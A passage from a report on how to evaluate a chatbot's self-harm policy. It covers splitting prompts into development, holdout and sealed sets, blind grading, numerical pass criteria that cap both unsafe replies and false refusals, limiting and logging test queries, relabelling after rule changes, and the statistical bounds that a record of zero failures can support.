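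### A protocol for 9,000 prompts

Suppose the team with the self-harm policy can generate 6,000 synthetic prompts and has 3,000 real messages that users agreed to share. All of them concern distress or self-harm, though many are harmless. The team appoints a custodian, a colleague outside the project who holds everything the team may not see. The table lists the main steps and the basis for each.

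| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Split by generator, template and source | Evidence: Fomin's classifiers did much worse on datasets left out of training |
| Have other people and another model write the sealed prompts | Judgement, extending the same evidence |
| Freeze the policy and the pass criterion | Mathematics: the simple error bounds assume it |
| Grade the replies blind | Judgement, with indirect evidence from Lynch and colleagues' biased graders |
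| Limit what each query reveals | Mathematics, and Bertran and colleagues' experiment with one-bit feedback |
| Log every query | Judgement |
| Report synthetic and real results separately | Evidence: Anthropic's self-harm results differed greatly between the two |
| Retire a set once its results have guided a change | Mathematics for the danger, judgement for the timing |

The set sizes are also a matter of judgement:

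| Set | Synthetic prompts | Real prompts | What the team learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 3,000 from models A and B, using 60 templates | 600 from a feedback button | Everything |
| Holdout | 1,000 from models A and B, using 20 other templates | 400 from the feedback button, from other users | Pass or fail, up to ten times |
| Sealed | 2,000 from model C and outside writers | 2,000 from an opt-in sample of ordinary conversations | One full set of rates, after the freeze |

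If the team shuffled all the synthetic prompts and divided them row by row, nearly every template would appear in all three sets. Users' messages would be spread across sets in the same way, so each user's messages stay in one set, and the sealed set includes only one message per user. If the custodian finds near copies in two sets, the development copy should be deleted, because deleting the sealed copy would remove the most typical messages from the final test.

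The opt-in sample belongs in the sealed set because it is closer to ordinary use than data from the feedback button, which people tend to press after a memorable reply. It still represents only users who consent.

The outside writers could be clinicians and crisis-line volunteers. They should receive a description of the users and the risks, but not the policy, the team's templates or its examples. A test written from the policy would share its gaps, as with the constitution behind Anthropic's classifiers. Model C should come from a different company, though this may add less variety than expected, because Mehri and colleagues' simulated users closely resembled each other. The outside writers should therefore write a good share of the prompts themselves, each about a different scenario.

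If an outside company hosts the chatbot, its servers will receive the sealed prompts, so the custodian needs at least an agreement that the company won't keep them.

### Freezing and grading

Before the final test, the team stores a dated copy of the policy, the model version, the system prompt, the filters and the grading instructions. If a change to any of these affects a reply, MLCommons treats the changed system as a new one, and the team should too.

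The pass criterion has to be numerical. Suppose each sealed half, synthetic and real, contains 1,200 risky prompts and 800 harmless ones. The team wants to be 95% sure that fewer than 2% of risky prompts get an unsafe reply and that the chatbot refuses fewer than 5% of harmless ones. To pass, the chatbot can give at most 15 unsafe replies and 29 false refusals in each half. A policy with a true unsafe rate of 1% would meet the limit on unsafe replies about 84% of the time. The limit on refusals is needed because a chatbot that refused everything could otherwise pass. AILuminate has this weakness, since it measures only hazardous replies.

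For blind grading, the custodian mixes replies from the new policy with replies from the old one and hides which is which. The graders also don't know whether a prompt is synthetic or real, although some will be easy to guess. With a criterion this strict, small grading errors matter. If graders wrongly mark 1% of safe replies as unsafe, they use up 12 of the 15 permitted failures. A second grader should review every flagged reply to remove false alarms, and a random sample of the others to look for missed failures.

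The two halves need separate results. Suppose the chatbot gives 4 unsafe replies to the synthetic prompts and 22 to the real messages. The pooled result, 26 in 2,400, would comfortably satisfy the 2% criterion, but the result for the real messages alone would fail it.

If the result is poor, the team can also check for adaptive overfitting by looking for a drop in performance on a fresh batch of prompts that models A and B generate from the development templates. A further drop on the sealed synthetic prompts comes from the change of writers and model, and any remaining drop on the real messages comes from differences between synthetic and real prompts.

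### Queries and retirement

During development, the team may test up to ten drafts on the holdout. The custodian tells them only whether each draft met every limit. If the holdout were much larger, Thresholdout or the Ladder could replace this rule. After ten pass-or-fail answers, the worst-case margin of error on the 1,000 synthetic prompts is 7.3 percentage points, so the team can use the holdout to detect a badly overfitted draft but not to certify a 2% failure rate.

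The log should record the date, the draft, the person who asked, the answer and what the team changed next. It should include abandoned drafts and failed runs, so nobody can try 27 variants and report only one.

Any set becomes development data once the team reads its failures or changes the policy because of its score. Losing the sealed set this way is serious, because its 2,000 real messages are hard to replace. When a draft fails, the team should therefore return to the development set first. If the team learns only that the draft failed, it can keep the sealed prompts as a holdout for later drafts, but the next final test still needs new prompts.

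The team could prepare for this by splitting the sealed set in half and saving one half for a second attempt. Each half would have 600 risky real messages, and a policy could give at most six unsafe replies to pass. The policy with a true rate of 1% would pass only about 61% of the time. Further attempts also raise the chance of a false pass. A policy with a true unsafe rate of exactly 2% has up to a 5% chance of passing each attempt, and up to a 14% chance of passing at least one of three attempts on fresh sets. Readers of the final result need to know how many attempts came before it.

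### When a revision changes the correct labels

Suppose the team decides to permit fiction about self-harm that describes no method, and 40 of the 1,200 risky messages in the sealed real set ask for such stories. The old labels are now wrong, but the team can't correct them without seeing the messages. It can proceed as follows:

1. The team freezes the new rules and gives its reasons for them, without reference to any score.
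2. People who have not seen the chatbot's replies relabel all three sets. The custodian keeps the old labels beside the new ones.
3. The custodian tells the team how many sealed labels changed, but not which.
4. The custodian recalculates the limits. With 1,160 risky and 840 harmless messages, the team may have 15 unsafe replies and 31 false refusals.
5. The custodian also grades stored replies from the old policy against the new labels, as in the first section.

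Pinterest's practice supports relabelling and keeping both versions, but the recommendation to hide the changed items is this report's own judgement. If the revision introduces a subject that the sealed set doesn't cover, the outside writers should add prompts about it, and the results on those prompts should be reported separately.

If the team permitted fiction because it had learned that the sealed test contained failures on stories, it has to retire the test set, even if it relabels the data.

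### What no failures can show

Suppose the chatbot fails on none of n independent test cases. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

With 3,000 clean cases, the bound is one in 1,000. A chatbot that fails once in 2,000 cases would still have a 22% chance of a perfect record, so ruling out that rate takes about 6,000 clean cases. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n.

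By this rule, a system with no violations in 1,000 prompts for one AILuminate hazard could still have a true violation rate of 0.3%, three times the limit for "Excellent".

Variants of one scenario again count as fewer cases. For n prompts with m variants per scenario and a correlation of ρ between the variants' results, the effective number of cases is roughly n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ). If the chatbot handles all five variants of each scenario alike, 3,000 prompts count as 600, and the bound rises to one in 200. Missed failures also raise the bound. If graders overlook a fifth of unsafe replies, 3,000 cases that appear clean give a bound of one in 800.

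In the protocol, finding no failures on the 1,200 risky real messages would put the failure rate below one in 400 for messages of that kind. The team can't improve this figure by adding the synthetic prompts, because they come from a different distribution. It also can't add the real messages from the development set, because it has already corrected the policy's failures on those. The team needs about 6,000 new real cases to rule out a rate of one in 2,000, and it may be able to collect them only after release, by grading samples of live conversations.
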